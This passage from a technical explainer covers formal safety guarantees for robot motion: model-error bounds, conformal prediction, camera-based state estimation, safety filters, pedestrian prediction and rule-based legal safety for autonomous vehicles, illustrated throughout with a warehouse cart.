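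The engineer can't work out B from the data, because a function can agree with every measurement and still have a narrow spike between two of them that makes its norm as large as you like. The engineer has to assume a value from knowledge of the physics, and a new environment can easily break this assumption. If the cart drives off dry concrete onto a patch of oil, its slip jumps at the edge of the patch. With the kernel above, no function with a jump has a finite norm, so no value of B is large enough.

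Over many steps, the reachable set can grow faster and faster. The ε for the next step is the widest band anywhere in the current set, and as the set grows, it takes in states further from the data, where the band is wider. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) argue in *Planning with Learned Dynamics* that Gaussian-process methods therefore can't plan over long horizons unless a known feedback controller limits the growth. The model's errors also add up, like those from the badly calibrated wheel, because a curve that is 0.3 cm too low at 1 m/s is too low at every step the cart takes at that speed.

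### Distance from the training data

Knuth and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant for the model's error, as distinct from the constant L for the robot's motion. Call it L_e. It is the fastest rate at which f − g can change between two nearby states or commands. At any new point, then,

model error ≤ error at the nearest training point + L_e · distance to that point

Suppose an engineer trains the cart's model with loads of 0, 50 and 100 kg. At those loads its predictions are off by at most 0.3 cm per step, and the error changes by at most 0.02 cm per kilogram. Every load up to 100 kg is within 25 kg of a training load, so ε is 0.3 + 0.02 × 25 = 0.8 cm and the tube has a radius of 8 cm. A load of 250 kg is 150 kg from the nearest training load, so ε is 3.3 cm and the tube no longer fits in the aisle.

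L_e is hard to find because f is unknown, so Knuth and colleagues estimate it from samples. They draw many random pairs of points, record the steepest change in error between the points of any pair, and repeat this with new pairs. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in samples, these maxima approach one of three types of distribution as the number of pairs grows. One type has a finite upper end, which is L_e. They fit a distribution of this type, test whether it matches the maxima, and add a margin so that the estimate is at least L_e with a probability of 97.5%.

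The method needs three such constants because it also has to bound how fast the learned model changes. The probability that all three estimates are high enough is 0.975³, or about 93%. The constants don't change during a trip, so this probability applies to a trip of any length. Strictly, though, it holds only in the limit of infinitely many pairs.

Their planner keeps the robot close to the training data. At each step it also checks that, according to the learned model, some permitted command would bring the robot back onto the plan in one step. The real robot then lands within ε of the plan, and the same correction works at the next step, so the error never exceeds ε, as if L were 0 in the tube formula. This works only if the robot has at least as many independent commands as state variables, which rules out the cart with steered wheels.

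Knuth and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated quadrotor and a simulated seven-joint Kuka arm. They compared it with a standard planner that ignored the distance to the data. The errors below are distances in state space, which for the quadrotor combine position and angles.

| | Quadrotor | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 7 |
| Training points | 9 million | 2,475 |
| Guaranteed bound ε | 0.134 | 0.111 |
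| Largest error, planner that stays near the data | about 0.01 | 0.038 |
| Largest error, standard planner | 153 | 1.27 |

The standard planner did badly even though it could use a model trained on more data. For the quadrotor, feedback increased the planner's average error because the feedback relied on a model that was badly wrong along the planned trajectory.

With obstacles added, the quadrotor followed 500 different plans and the arm followed 20, all without a collision. The arm's largest error was 0.107, just under the bound of 0.111. The arm's plans were not fully proven safe, because the software checked for collisions only at randomly chosen positions near each plan and could have missed one.

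The method assumes that the true motion has no randomness. If the same command in the same state leads to two different results, the slope between those two samples is infinite and no L_e exists. The cart's random slips would violate this assumption.

In a new environment, the link between distance from the training data and the model's error fails first, because the distance covers only the variables in the data. If someone mops the floor, the cart can carry exactly 50 kg, matching a training point at zero distance, and still slip five times as much as the model learned.

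### Quantiles of past errors

Conformal prediction requires neither a smoothness norm nor a slope. The engineer runs the finished model on n trips that played no part in its training and records the largest model error on each. The bound is the

⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest

of these n errors, where the brackets mean rounding up. On a new trip, the model's error stays within this bound throughout with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

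The proof is a counting argument. If the new trip is like the n recorded trips, its error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all the trips are ranked by error. With 99 recorded trips and δ = 0.1, the bound is the 90th smallest recorded error. The new trip exceeds this bound only if its error is among the ten largest of the 100.

With 99 trips and δ = 0.01, the bound is the 99th smallest error, which is the largest. For any smaller δ, the bound would have to be the 100th smallest of 99 errors, which doesn't exist, so the only valid bound is infinity. To get a finite bound, the engineer needs at least 1/δ − 1 trips, which is 9,999 for a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. The table shows how long the required trips take if each trip down the aisle lasts ten seconds.

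| Failure probability δ | Trips needed | Driving time |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 9 | 90 seconds |
| 10⁻² | 99 | 17 minutes |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9,999 | 28 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 999,999 | 116 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 999,999,999 | 317 years |

Even then, the promised probability is an average over all the sets of trips the engineer might have recorded. A set that happens to contain no bad trips gives a bound that is too small. With 9,999 independent trips, there is about a 14% chance that the true failure probability is more than twice the intended 10⁻⁴.

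The new trip must be "like the others" in a precise sense called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of all n + 1 trips would not change the probability of any set of results. Independent trips under the same conditions are exchangeable, but trips over a week in which the floor gets steadily dirtier are not, because the latest trip tends to be the worst. The steps of one trip aren't exchangeable either, because each step resembles the one before. An engineer therefore can't replace 9,999 trips with 9,999 steps from a single 17-minute drive.

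### Conformal contraction

Because the recorded error is the largest on a whole trip, the resulting bound covers every step at once and can replace w̄ in a tube. *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto, 2025) does this for robots in continuous time. A neural network predicts the disturbance from the robot's state and previous command, and the controller cancels as much of it as the motors allow. The remaining disturbance, called the residual, includes the network's mistakes, the effect of using the previous command instead of the current one, and any push in a direction the motors can't counter.

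Let s be the conformal bound on the largest residual during a trip. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance d between the actual and planned states, measured with the contraction metric, satisfies

d(t) ≤ d(0) · e^(−λt) + (√m̄ · s/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

throughout the trip. Here λ is the rate of contraction, and m̄ is the most by which the metric can enlarge a squared length. The tube's radius is √m̄ · s/λ, and the planner enlarges the obstacles by that amount as before.

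For a simulated system with three state variables, Wei and colleagues trained the network on 1,260 trajectories and calibrated the bound on another 540. They set δ to 0.05, so s was the 514th smallest of the 540 residuals. The system stayed inside the tube in 96.7% of 245 test runs, above the guaranteed 95%. Without the network's correction, most trajectories left the tube.

They also simulated an aircraft that takes off vertically and flies around obstacles. It stayed in its tube on all ten flights, but an aircraft that left its tube on one flight in 20 would still have about a 60% chance of staying inside for all ten. With only 540 calibration runs, no choice of settings could have given a failure probability below about 0.2%.

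Both tests ran in simulation, where the true disturbance is known at every instant. On a real robot, the engineer would have to infer it from measurements, and the measurement errors would also enter s. The bound replaces only the assumption about the disturbance. Wei and colleagues' method still needs a contraction metric that is valid for the nominal model, whereas the later method of D'Silva and Tsukamoto does not.

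### When the robot's plans change the data

A robot can break exchangeability by using the bound. Suppose the engineer calibrates the cart's model on trips down the middle of the aisle, where the floor is smooth. The planner then enlarges the racks and pallets by the new tube and steers further to the right, over a strip of worn floor that the calibration trips didn't cover. The new trips are no longer exchangeable with the recorded ones, even though the warehouse hasn't changed.

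Wei and colleagues point out this problem in their own method and propose fixing it by splitting the calibration data. The engineer uses one part to compute a tube for planning, then calibrates again on the other part. For this to work, the second set of trips must follow plans made with the first tube, and the planner must keep using that tube afterwards. Each further change to the planner would require new data.

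Adaptive versions of conformal prediction drop exchangeability and adjust the bound during operation. After every step, the software checks whether the model's error exceeded the bound, which counts as a miss. It then updates the failure probability that it uses to compute the next bound:

δ(t+1) = δ(t) + η · (δ − miss(t))

Here miss(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and η is a small step size. A miss lowers δ(t), which widens the next bound, and every step without a miss narrows it slightly. Once δ(t) falls to zero, the bound is infinite and no miss is possible. Once it reaches 1, the bound is empty and every step is a miss. So δ(t) can never go more than η beyond the range from 0 to 1. Adding up the updates over T steps shows that the fraction of misses differs from δ by at most

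(1 + η)/(ηT)

This holds for any sequence of errors, even if someone pours oil on the floor halfway through. With η = 0.01, the fraction of misses over 10,000 steps (17 minutes) is within about one percentage point of the target.

That guarantee limits the average miss rate over a long run but gives little assurance about any particular moment. If δ is 0.01, the cart's bound can miss once every ten seconds on average. Misses are likely to come when conditions get worse, because the bound widens only after a miss. The first miss on the oil could send the cart into a rack, even if the bound holds for thousands of steps before and after it. A useless rule can also meet the target. For example, a bound that is infinite on 99 of every 100 steps and empty on the remaining one has a miss rate of exactly 1%.

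For small failure probabilities, the bound on the average miss rate takes a long time to become useful. With a target of 10⁻⁴ and η = 0.01, the cart needs about a million steps, or 28 hours, before the formula guarantees a miss rate below twice the target. The software must also measure each error soon after it occurs. Wei and colleagues leave control with non-exchangeable data to future work. Engineers have applied adaptive versions to planning around moving people and vehicles, where the robot's behaviour can also change the data.

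### Reading a position from a camera image

A cart that navigates by camera has another source of error, even if its motion model is perfect. A program, usually a trained neural network, has to estimate the cart's position from each image. The feedback then corrects the estimated offset, so an error in the estimate moves the cart.

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, bound this error for robots with known, linear motion. Their bound is similar to the one that Knuth and colleagues use for motion models. If the robot is within a radius r of a position where someone took a training image, the error of the estimate is at most

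R₀ + S · distance from that position

where R₀ is the largest error on the training images and S limits how fast the error grows.

This seems circular. The estimate is accurate only while the robot stays near the training positions, and the robot stays near them only while the estimate is accurate. Dean and colleagues get around this by combining the two statements. Let D be the furthest the robot would stray from the training positions with a perfect camera. Let Φ be the most that a camera error of 1 cm can shift the robot, in centimetres. The robot's distance from the training positions is then at most D plus Φ times the camera error. Substituting the bound on the camera error gives

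distance from the training positions ≤ (D + ΦR₀)/(1 − SΦ)

as long as SΦ is below 1 and the result is no greater than r.

The cart's training images come from along the centre line. Slips alone can push the cart 10 cm from that line, so D is 10 cm. Φ is 1, because a constant camera error of 1 cm makes the feedback settle 1 cm off centre. If R₀ is 1 cm and S is 0.2, the cart stays within 11/0.8, or about 14 cm, of the centre line, and the camera error stays below 4 cm. If S is 0.7, the limit is 37 cm, which is more than the aisle allows. If S is 1 or more, there is no limit. Correcting a larger share of the offset at each step would reduce D but leave Φ at 1, because a constant camera error would still make the cart settle just as far off centre, only sooner.

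Dean and colleagues therefore include the condition on Φ when they design the controller. They also show that the condition can't be relaxed in general, because for some robots, whenever Φ reaches 1/S, there is an error function with slope S that prevents the robot from settling at its target.

They tested the method with images from CARLA, a driving simulator. The motion was simpler than a real car's because the controller could command acceleration directly along two axes. One perception program was a neural network trained on about 30,000 images. Another matched each new image to a database of about 200 reference images with known positions. Over 200 runs for each controller, the controllers designed with the condition stayed near the training data. Standard controllers, which treated the program's output as an ordinary noisy signal, drifted away from the data until perception failed.

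### Why cameras need so much data

A low average error would not be enough for such a guarantee. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) gives an example of a robot that drifts away from its target unless feedback holds it there. The camera program is exactly right everywhere within a known interval except at a single point, where it gives the position as zero. Its average error is zero because a single point has no width. But if the planned path passes through that point, the one wrong reading can push the robot out of the interval. The program has no information about positions outside the interval and continues to give zero there, so the robot keeps moving away from its target.

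The engineer must therefore bound the error at every position, which takes far more data than bounding an average. Dean and Recht analyse a simple program that averages the positions of the training images most similar to the current one. If it averages over a wide range of images, it includes some from positions too far away. If the range is narrow, only a few images remain, and the noise in their recorded positions doesn't cancel. Balancing the two leads to a bound on the cost of imperfect perception that shrinks as

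(1/T)^(1/(p+4))

where T is the number of training images and p is the number of state variables that affect the image. Halving the bound takes 32 times as many images if only the cart's sideways position matters, 128 times as many for three variables, and about 1,000 times as many for six.

Estimating S also takes a lot of data. Dean and colleagues take extra images on a grid around each training position and use the steepest observed change, plus a margin. If the grid needs ten points per variable, each training position requires ten extra images for one variable and a million for six. The margin depends on another smoothness constant, which the engineer has to assume. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that bounds of this kind tend to contain constants nobody can measure in practice, and that a new controller visits different states from the one that collected the data.

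Dean and Recht assume that each camera position produces a unique image, which they consider reasonable where there are enough visual features. A warehouse with rows of identical racks may not meet this condition, because two aisles can look the same. The image must also depend only on the position, and this is the first premise that a new environment breaks. If someone restocks the shelves or switches off half the lights, the cart's camera captures a different image from the same spot, and the cart's distance from a training position no longer limits the error.

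### Safety filters with an uncertain position

A control barrier function also needs the cart's true distance from the rack. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin for the camera's error. Let x̂ be the estimated state and ε_c a bound on the error of the estimate. In the notation used earlier for barrier functions, each command u must satisfy

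∇h(x̂) · (a(x̂) + B(x̂)u) ≥ −α(h(x̂)) + ε_c · (K₁ + K₂ + K₃‖u‖)

K₁, K₂ and K₃ are the Lipschitz constants of ∇h · a, α(h) and ∇h · B. They limit how much the terms of the ordinary condition can change if the true state differs from the estimate.

The earlier filter let the cart approach a rack at up to 2h cm/s, where h was its distance from the rack in centimetres. Only K₂ matters for that cart, and it is 2 per second. If the camera can be wrong by 5 cm, the margin is 10 cm/s. At an estimated distance of 30 cm, the limit falls from 60 to 50 cm/s. At an estimated 5 cm, the cart must stop approaching because it may already be touching the rack.

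On other robots, the effect of a command depends on the state, so K₃ is above zero and larger commands require a larger margin. If the camera error is big enough, no command satisfies the condition. Programmers often let the software relax the condition at a penalty so that it always finds a command, but the guarantee doesn't cover the steps where the software relaxes the condition.

To use this filter, the engineer must know ε_c in advance. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, design a filter without it. They replace the margin with

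γ₁y + γ₂y²

where y is the size of ∇h · B, which measures how strongly commands affect the distance to danger, and γ₁ and γ₂ are positive numbers that the engineer chooses. If the camera error is below a certain threshold, the robot stays in the original safe set. For larger errors, it stays in an enlarged set that can extend past the original edge. If the motors have no limits, a filter of this kind exists whenever an ordinary barrier function does.

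The engineer still needs ε_c to know which of these guarantees applies. For the cart, y is 1, so the new margin is γ₁ + γ₂. Suppose the engineer sets it to 10 cm/s. If the camera is wrong by up to 5 cm, the cart stays clear of the rack. If it is wrong by 8 cm, the guarantee only limits the cart to 3 cm past the edge of the safe set, and that point is inside the rack. An enlarged set is useful only if the engineer has left free space between the original edge and the hazard.

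In one simulation by Nanayakkara and colleagues, a wheeled robot was set to follow a winding path that repeatedly left a corridor 2 units wide. They distorted the estimated state so that the robot always seemed safer than it was. With an ordinary barrier function, the robot broke the safety condition with errors of no more than 0.1 in each state variable. The new filter kept it safe up to a much larger error. But when γ₁ and γ₂ were both 2 and the error was only 0.1, the robot stayed near the centre of the corridor and barely followed the path. Very large values of γ₁ and γ₂ can also weaken the guarantee, because small changes in the estimate then cause sharp changes in the commands.

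They also compared the two approaches on a system with one state variable that started slightly outside its safe set. When the camera error exceeded a certain level, the measurement-robust filter let the state grow without limit, while their approach kept it bounded. Both guarantees depend on an estimate of the camera error that the engineer learns from images of known places, and this estimate is the first to become unreliable in an unfamiliar building.

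### What a sensor rules out

Sometimes the sensor itself provides too little information for any controller to be safe. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, calculate an upper limit on success that applies to every possible controller, including neural networks of any size. For a task with a single decision, the limit depends on two numbers. One is q, the probability of success for the best plan that ignores the sensor. The other is I, the mutual information between the sensor's reading and the true state, which measures how much the reading reveals. In the most familiar version, the limit is the largest p for which

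p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

Suppose a pallet blocks either the left or the right half of the aisle, with equal probability, and the cart has to choose a side. Without a sensor, it succeeds half the time, so q is 0.5. A sensor that correctly identifies the clear side 72% of the time provides about 0.1 units of information (with natural logarithms). The formula then limits any controller to a 72% success rate, which the cart can reach by always following the sensor.

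The limit depends on the task as well as the sensor. In one example, a robot must reach a goal in a row of cells without falling into lava, but it doesn't know which cell it is in. Moving left once and then right twice brings it to the goal from any starting cell, because a wall stops it at the left end. Like Mason's plan for the point and the hole, this plan uses the shape of the surroundings in place of accurate sensing. It earns an average reward of 3.425, and the calculated limit is 3.5 even for a sensor that gives random readings.

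Avoiding scattered obstacles requires much more information. Majumdar and colleagues simulated a robot with six cylinders placed at random in front of it and ten manoeuvres to choose from. Its depth sensor measured distances along several rays, with a typical error of 30 cm, and missed an obstacle on 5% of them. They calculated from random samples, with 95% confidence, that no controller with five rays can avoid a collision more than 79% of the time. A neural network with 50 rays avoided collisions about 86% of the time. An engineer who needs 86% can therefore rule out the five-ray sensor before writing any control software.

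Sensor range and noise also affect performance. A network with a sensor range of 1.5 m performed better than any controller could with a range of 0.9 m. Majumdar and colleagues cite the dispute over whether driverless cars can rely on cameras alone as motivation, but their examples are far smaller. For tasks with many steps, their method has to go through every possible sequence of actions, which quickly becomes impractical.

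The calculation also assumes an accurate model of the sensor. If a warehouse installs glass doors, the depth sensor may miss them far more than 5% of the time. The true limit on safe operation is then lower than the calculated one, so a sensor that seemed good enough for the task may not be.

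## Predicting people and other moving agents

Even a perfect sensor measures only where a person is now. If the warehouse opens the aisle to staff on foot, the cart's computer also has to predict where each of them will be by the time the cart can stop. If it predicts that a worker will stand still but the worker walks off at 2 m/s, the error grows by 20 cm at every step, 20 times the cart's largest slip on a dry floor.

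Feedback keeps the cart's own error within 10 cm because it steers the cart back towards its path. Feedback can't steer the worker, so the bound on the worker's position grows by the full 20 cm per step. A new measurement of the worker's position resets that bound, as a position fix does, but the cart still needs time to respond.

People also react to the robot. When the cart slows down, a worker may step left, stop or hurry across, whereas how slippery the floor is doesn't depend on the cart's planned path. Data on how people move can therefore become misleading as soon as the robot changes its behaviour.

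### Everywhere a pedestrian could be

A pedestrian who may walk at up to 2 m/s in any direction could be anywhere in a disc with a radius of 6 m and an area of 113 m² after three seconds. Two people standing 12 m apart across a hall 24 m wide can block it for any robot that needs three seconds to reach them, because their discs touch each other and the walls.

The cart has the same problem with a single worker. At 1 m/s, braking at 0.5 m/s², it needs two seconds and 1 m to stop. The worker can cover 4 m in that time, so the cart has to start braking when they are still 5 m apart, and the worker can still walk into it after it stops.

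Koschi, Pek and colleagues, in *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, shrink the disc by also limiting acceleration. If a pedestrian has a known position and velocity and can accelerate by at most a in any direction, then after time t they must be within

½ · a · t²

of the point they would have reached at constant velocity. By default, a is 0.6 m/s² and the top speed is 2 m/s, roughly where walking turns into running. For someone standing still, the radius after three seconds falls from 6 m to 2.7 m and the area to 23 m².

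In a test with recordings of 11 pedestrians, the predicted sets always contained the real positions. But all 11 were walking, and the sets also allowed for errors of up to 1.5 m/s in measured speed, which made them considerably larger. Pedestrians can easily exceed an acceleration limit of 0.6 m/s². Going from standing to a brisk walk of 1.5 m/s within a second takes more than twice that. The software raises its limits when it measures a higher value, but by then the pedestrian has already started to move.

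### The freezing robot

Trautman and Krause (2010) described the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. When a robot plans around such predictions in a crowd above a certain level of complexity, its planner rejects every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, although a usable path typically exists.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that better predictions can't solve this problem. Even if the planner is given the exact path each person will take, as long as it treats those paths as fixed, the robot's best path gets worse without limit as more people enter a room of a given size, because each person takes up more of the free space. Uncertainty makes this worse because each person's possible positions cover a larger area. Even a sparse crowd can cause trouble if a few people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder,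 because the planner finds no gap, although the people would let the robot through.

Trautman's remedy is to predict the people and the robot together. Each gets a Gaussian process over whole paths, and the software multiplies the probabilities of those paths by a factor for every pair at every moment:

1 − α · exp(−d²/(2h²))

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room they keep, and α, between 0.9 and 0.99, sets how strongly they avoid each other. If α is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when they are in the same place, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.99 at 3h. Combinations in which two paths nearly meet therefore become improbable. The robot follows its own path from the most probable combination, in which everyone gives way a little. If someone keeps walking straight ahead, the measurements gradually outweigh the assumption that they will give way, and the robot goes around them.

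Trautman tested this in 488 runs with several planners in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime, using overhead cameras to track the diners. In crowds approaching one person per square metre, a version that also modelled people's possible destinations did about as well as humans steering the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted each person separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often as this version. A simple reactive planner was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

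These runs are good evidence that a robot in a crowd has to count on some cooperation, but they don't provide a guarantee. The factor never reaches zero, so a collision in the model is improbable but still possible, and nobody has proved a limit on how often a real person will fail to step aside.

### Assuming that others obey the rules

On a road, a planner can leave illegal movements out of its predictions. This makes the predicted sets much smaller, but it also assumes that other road users obey the law.

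Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, turns driving rules into distances that a car must keep. One of them is that a driver must not run into the car in front. Suppose both cars travel at speed v, the rear car needs a time ρ to react and then brakes at b, and the front car brakes at no more than B, which is at least b. If the rear car doesn't accelerate while reacting, it needs a gap of at least

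vρ + v²/(2b) − v²/(2B)

At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second, b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap is about 14 m. If the front car hits a fallen tree and stops instantly, the last term disappears and the rear car needs about 26 m. The rule therefore depends on the limit B just as a tube depends on w̄.

Pek and Althoff object in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* that RSS assumes common-sense behaviour that other drivers may not show, and that it lacks a formal specification against which a car can check its plans. They promote a rival method that also assumes others follow rules. Its main advantage is that it states those rules precisely enough for software to check plans against them while the car is driving.

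Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the resulting guarantee legal safety. It means that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. In each planning cycle, the method of Pek and Althoff works as follows:

1. An ordinary planner proposes a trajectory based on what other road users will most likely do.
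2. The software computes every place those road users could legally occupy over the next few seconds.
3. It finds the last moment at which the car could leave the proposed trajectory and still avoid all those places.
4. From that moment, it plans a fail-safe trajectory, such as braking or swerving, which ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely. Standing still in a suitable place qualifies, but standing in the middle of a junction doesn't.
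5. If steps 3 and 4 succeed, the car follows the new trajectory. If they fail, it carries out the fail-safe trajectory from the previous cycle.

A car that starts with a verified fail-safe trajectory always has one, because it keeps the old one until it finds another. The guarantee therefore has no time limit, even though each prediction covers only a few seconds.

The method also makes freezing less likely, because only the short verified part of the route and the emergency manoeuvre have to be safe in the worst case. A planner that had to allow for every legal movement along its whole route would reject most routes in dense traffic. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) gives an example from recorded traffic in Munich. A car wants to move into the left lane, where another vehicle is approaching from behind and may legally accelerate.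 The first planned emergency manoeuvre would take the car back into the right lane. When the software checks again 0.6 seconds later, the gap is still large enough, and the car completes the lane change without using the emergency manoeuvre.

Pek tested the method in 127 runs with a BMW on a fenced track, including encounters with simulated vehicles and pedestrians. In further tests on the Munich recordings, the safety layer prevented collisions even when one planner ignored all other road users, by stepping in more often. But the people in these recordings couldn't react to the simulated car, so the tests don't show how they would have responded to its braking and swerving.

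### When someone breaks a rule

Koschi and colleagues try to anticipate some violations. Their software normally assumes that pedestrians stay off the road except at crossings, but it drops this assumption for anyone moving too fast to stop at the kerb. With a deceleration of 0.6 m/s², someone walking towards the road at 1.5 m/s needs 1.9 m to stop, so the software predicts that they will step onto the road if they are closer than that. If they go too far into the road to be just stepping off the kerb, it predicts that they will cross by the shortest route.

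A pedestrian who walks along the pavement and suddenly turns gives less warning. In one of Pek's recordings, a man looking at his phone does this. The safety layer stopped the car from hitting him, but Pek had removed the rule against crossing for him before he turned. Pek suggests that a separate program could decide when to remove the rule, but safety would then depend on that program detecting the danger in time.

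People can also be out of sight, so Pek's software places imaginary road users at the edge of the sensors' view. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) extends the predictions to road users who may be hidden behind other objects.

To find out how often the safety layer would intervene, Pek recorded a human driver on a 17 km route in and around Munich and ran the software on the data afterwards. On the drive with the most interventions, which lasted 21 minutes, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, and Pek examined each failure.

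| Why the check failed | Checks | Pek's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | Justified |
| Very uncertain data about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Justified |
| Software lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | False alarm |
| Solver failed for unknown reasons | 14 | False alarm |
| Vehicle left the mapped road | 7 | False alarm |

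The software ran almost five checks per second, so a failure rate of 1.6% meant nearly five failures per minute. Many probably belonged to the same incidents, since a situation that fails one check often fails the next. More complete traffic rules would remove the largest group of false alarms.

The seven failures in the last row all came from one vehicle that turned into a parking area missing from the map. Without lanes or driving directions, the software could only assume that the vehicle might do anything physically possible. The area it predicted the vehicle could reach grew until it included the test car's position. The vehicle was only parking, but the test car would have slowed from 49 to 32 km/h in 1.75 seconds, the longest intervention of the drive.

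### Learning from recorded movements

Traffic law barely restricts where people walk on a pavement or in a shop, but engineers can record the paths they take. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) train a neural network to predict pedestrians' paths. They then use conformal prediction to draw a circle around each predicted position, and the planner keeps the robot outside the circles. This approach relies on the people the robot meets moving like those in the recordings.

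Lindemann and colleagues divide the allowed failure probability among the steps of a trip so that the guarantee covers the whole trip. In one simulation, they allowed a 5% chance of failure over 20 steps, or 0.25% per step. With 2,000 recordings for calibration, the radius of each circle was the 1,996th smallest error. They checked predictions made at the start of a trip against 500 new recordings, and in 498 of them the pedestrians stayed inside the circles throughout.

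In a second test, a simulated car crossed a junction with four pedestrians 100 times. It came too close to someone in one run, well within the 5% allowance. This result is encouraging, but the theorem didn't strictly cover those runs, because the calculation covered only 30 of the 60 steps in each run and the researchers let the planner relax the safety condition when it could find no other plan.

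The theorem also requires that the robot's actions don't change how people move. The junction test met this condition because the pedestrians followed recorded paths. Lindemann and colleagues consider the condition approximately true for a car that drives cautiously, but they leave a full treatment of how people react to the robot for later work.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, tackle these reactions directly. The difficulty is circular, because the car's plan depends on the size of the circle around a pedestrian, and the pedestrian's behaviour, which determines the right size, depends on the plan. Their method proceeds in rounds. The car drives repeatedly with one plan, the software measures the prediction errors, and the planner then makes a new plan with a circle of radius

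measured radius + β · change in the plan

where β limits how far a pedestrian's path can shift when the car's commands change by one unit. If the measured radius is 1 m, β is 0.5 m per m/s² and the new plan accelerates by up to 1 m/s² more, the new radius is 1.5 m. The rounds settle down if a change in the radius always leads to a smaller change in the next round. In the examples, a car with a pedestrian and a quadcopter, both the safety guarantee and the convergence held.

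This guarantee requires a first radius that is known to be safe, and a finite β. A pedestrian at a kerb may not have a finite β. If someone crosses when a car seems slow enough and waits when it seems slightly faster, a tiny change in the car's speed can determine whether they are at the kerb or in the middle of the road. Only a β so large that the car can hardly change its plan would cover such a decision.

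Each round also needs a lot of data. To limit the failure probability to 5% with 99% confidence, the formula requires more than 920 runs with the same plan before it gives any radius. Limiting it to 0.1% requires about 2.3 million runs. Few operators could collect that much data on real pedestrians after every change of plan.

Other researchers reduce the need for real encounters by simulating how people or other agents react to the robot. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) alternates between planning a robot's path and simulating the crowd's response, so its circles are only as reliable as the simulated people. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) also recalibrates repeatedly as other agents react to the robot's caution, and gives conditions under which the process converges. In simulations with two or three agents, it raised success rates by up to 9.6% compared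 with other conformal methods.

Rare behaviour is another difficulty. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) found in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* that learned models badly misjudge its probability.

### Treating the encounter as a game

Engineers can use game theory to calculate people's reactions from their goals, without first recording how they respond to every plan. They assign each agent a quantity to minimize, such as lost time plus a large penalty for a collision, and look for an equilibrium, a set of plans in which no agent can do better by changing only its own plan.

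Suppose the cart and a worker reach the crossing of two aisles at the same moment, and each can go or wait. If only one waits, it loses two seconds. If both wait, each loses four seconds, and if both go, they collide. The two obvious equilibria are that the cart goes and the worker waits, or the reverse. Either works well, but the calculation doesn't determine which one the worker expects. If both go, each expecting the other to wait, they collide even though each followed a sensible plan.

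A game model thus adds the assumptions that the engineer knows people's objectives, that people act on them, and that everyone expects the same equilibrium. The worst-case game of Bansal and colleagues needs none of these because it treats the worker as an opponent trying to cause a collision, but it produces the 6 m disc again. At the other extreme, a planner can assume that people will always make way for the robot. Trautman warns that this would make the robot obnoxious and potentially dangerous, and instead models everyone as giving way to each other.

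Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues say that planners that model interaction tend to perform better in practice than those that don't, but that earlier planners of this kind offered no safety guarantee. Their method provides one by bounding how strongly people can react, so it doesn't require knowing why they react.

### Not colliding and not causing a collision

A right-of-way rule settles the game at the crossing because everyone knows which equilibrium to expect. It also makes it possible to guarantee legal safety, which means that the car won't cause a collision. The stronger guarantee, that it will never be in one, is impossible for any robot that shares a space with people, because anyone can walk into it while it stands still. As Inverse reported, legal safety doesn't protect against someone who deliberately drives into traffic, since that isn't a legal manoeuvre.

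This suits roads fairly well because the rules are written down, drivers have to learn them, and software can express many of them as limits on where a vehicle may go. Pek and Althoff add that, if a collision occurs, the manufacturer can show that another road user broke the rules.

But blame isn't always so easy to assign. Koschi and colleagues point out that, under the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a driver must still take precautions to avoid endangering a pedestrian who breaks the rules. If a child is playing beside the road, a car programmed to assume the child will stay on the pavement may be at fault. The software therefore has to detect when it can't legally assume that pedestrians will follow the rules.

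Homes have no agreed right-of-way rules, so the set of permitted movements contains everything a person is physically able to do, including a toddler crawling under the robot. For an adult, that set is again the 6 m disc, which is larger than most rooms. Kehler (2025), in *Statistical Runtime Verification for Geometric Motion Planning*, notes that professional kitchens and operating theatres also lack clear rules, although mistakes there can be dangerous. An overcautious robot in a busy kitchen may stall, and a cook carrying hot oil may have to squeeze past it.

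A warehouse owner can set rules where none exist. If staff must leave the aisle when a warning light flashes, the cart can wait for them to go and then drive as if the aisle were closed to people. Its guarantee covers workers who obey the light, but not someone who misses it because they are facing away.

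## How much evidence the assumptions need

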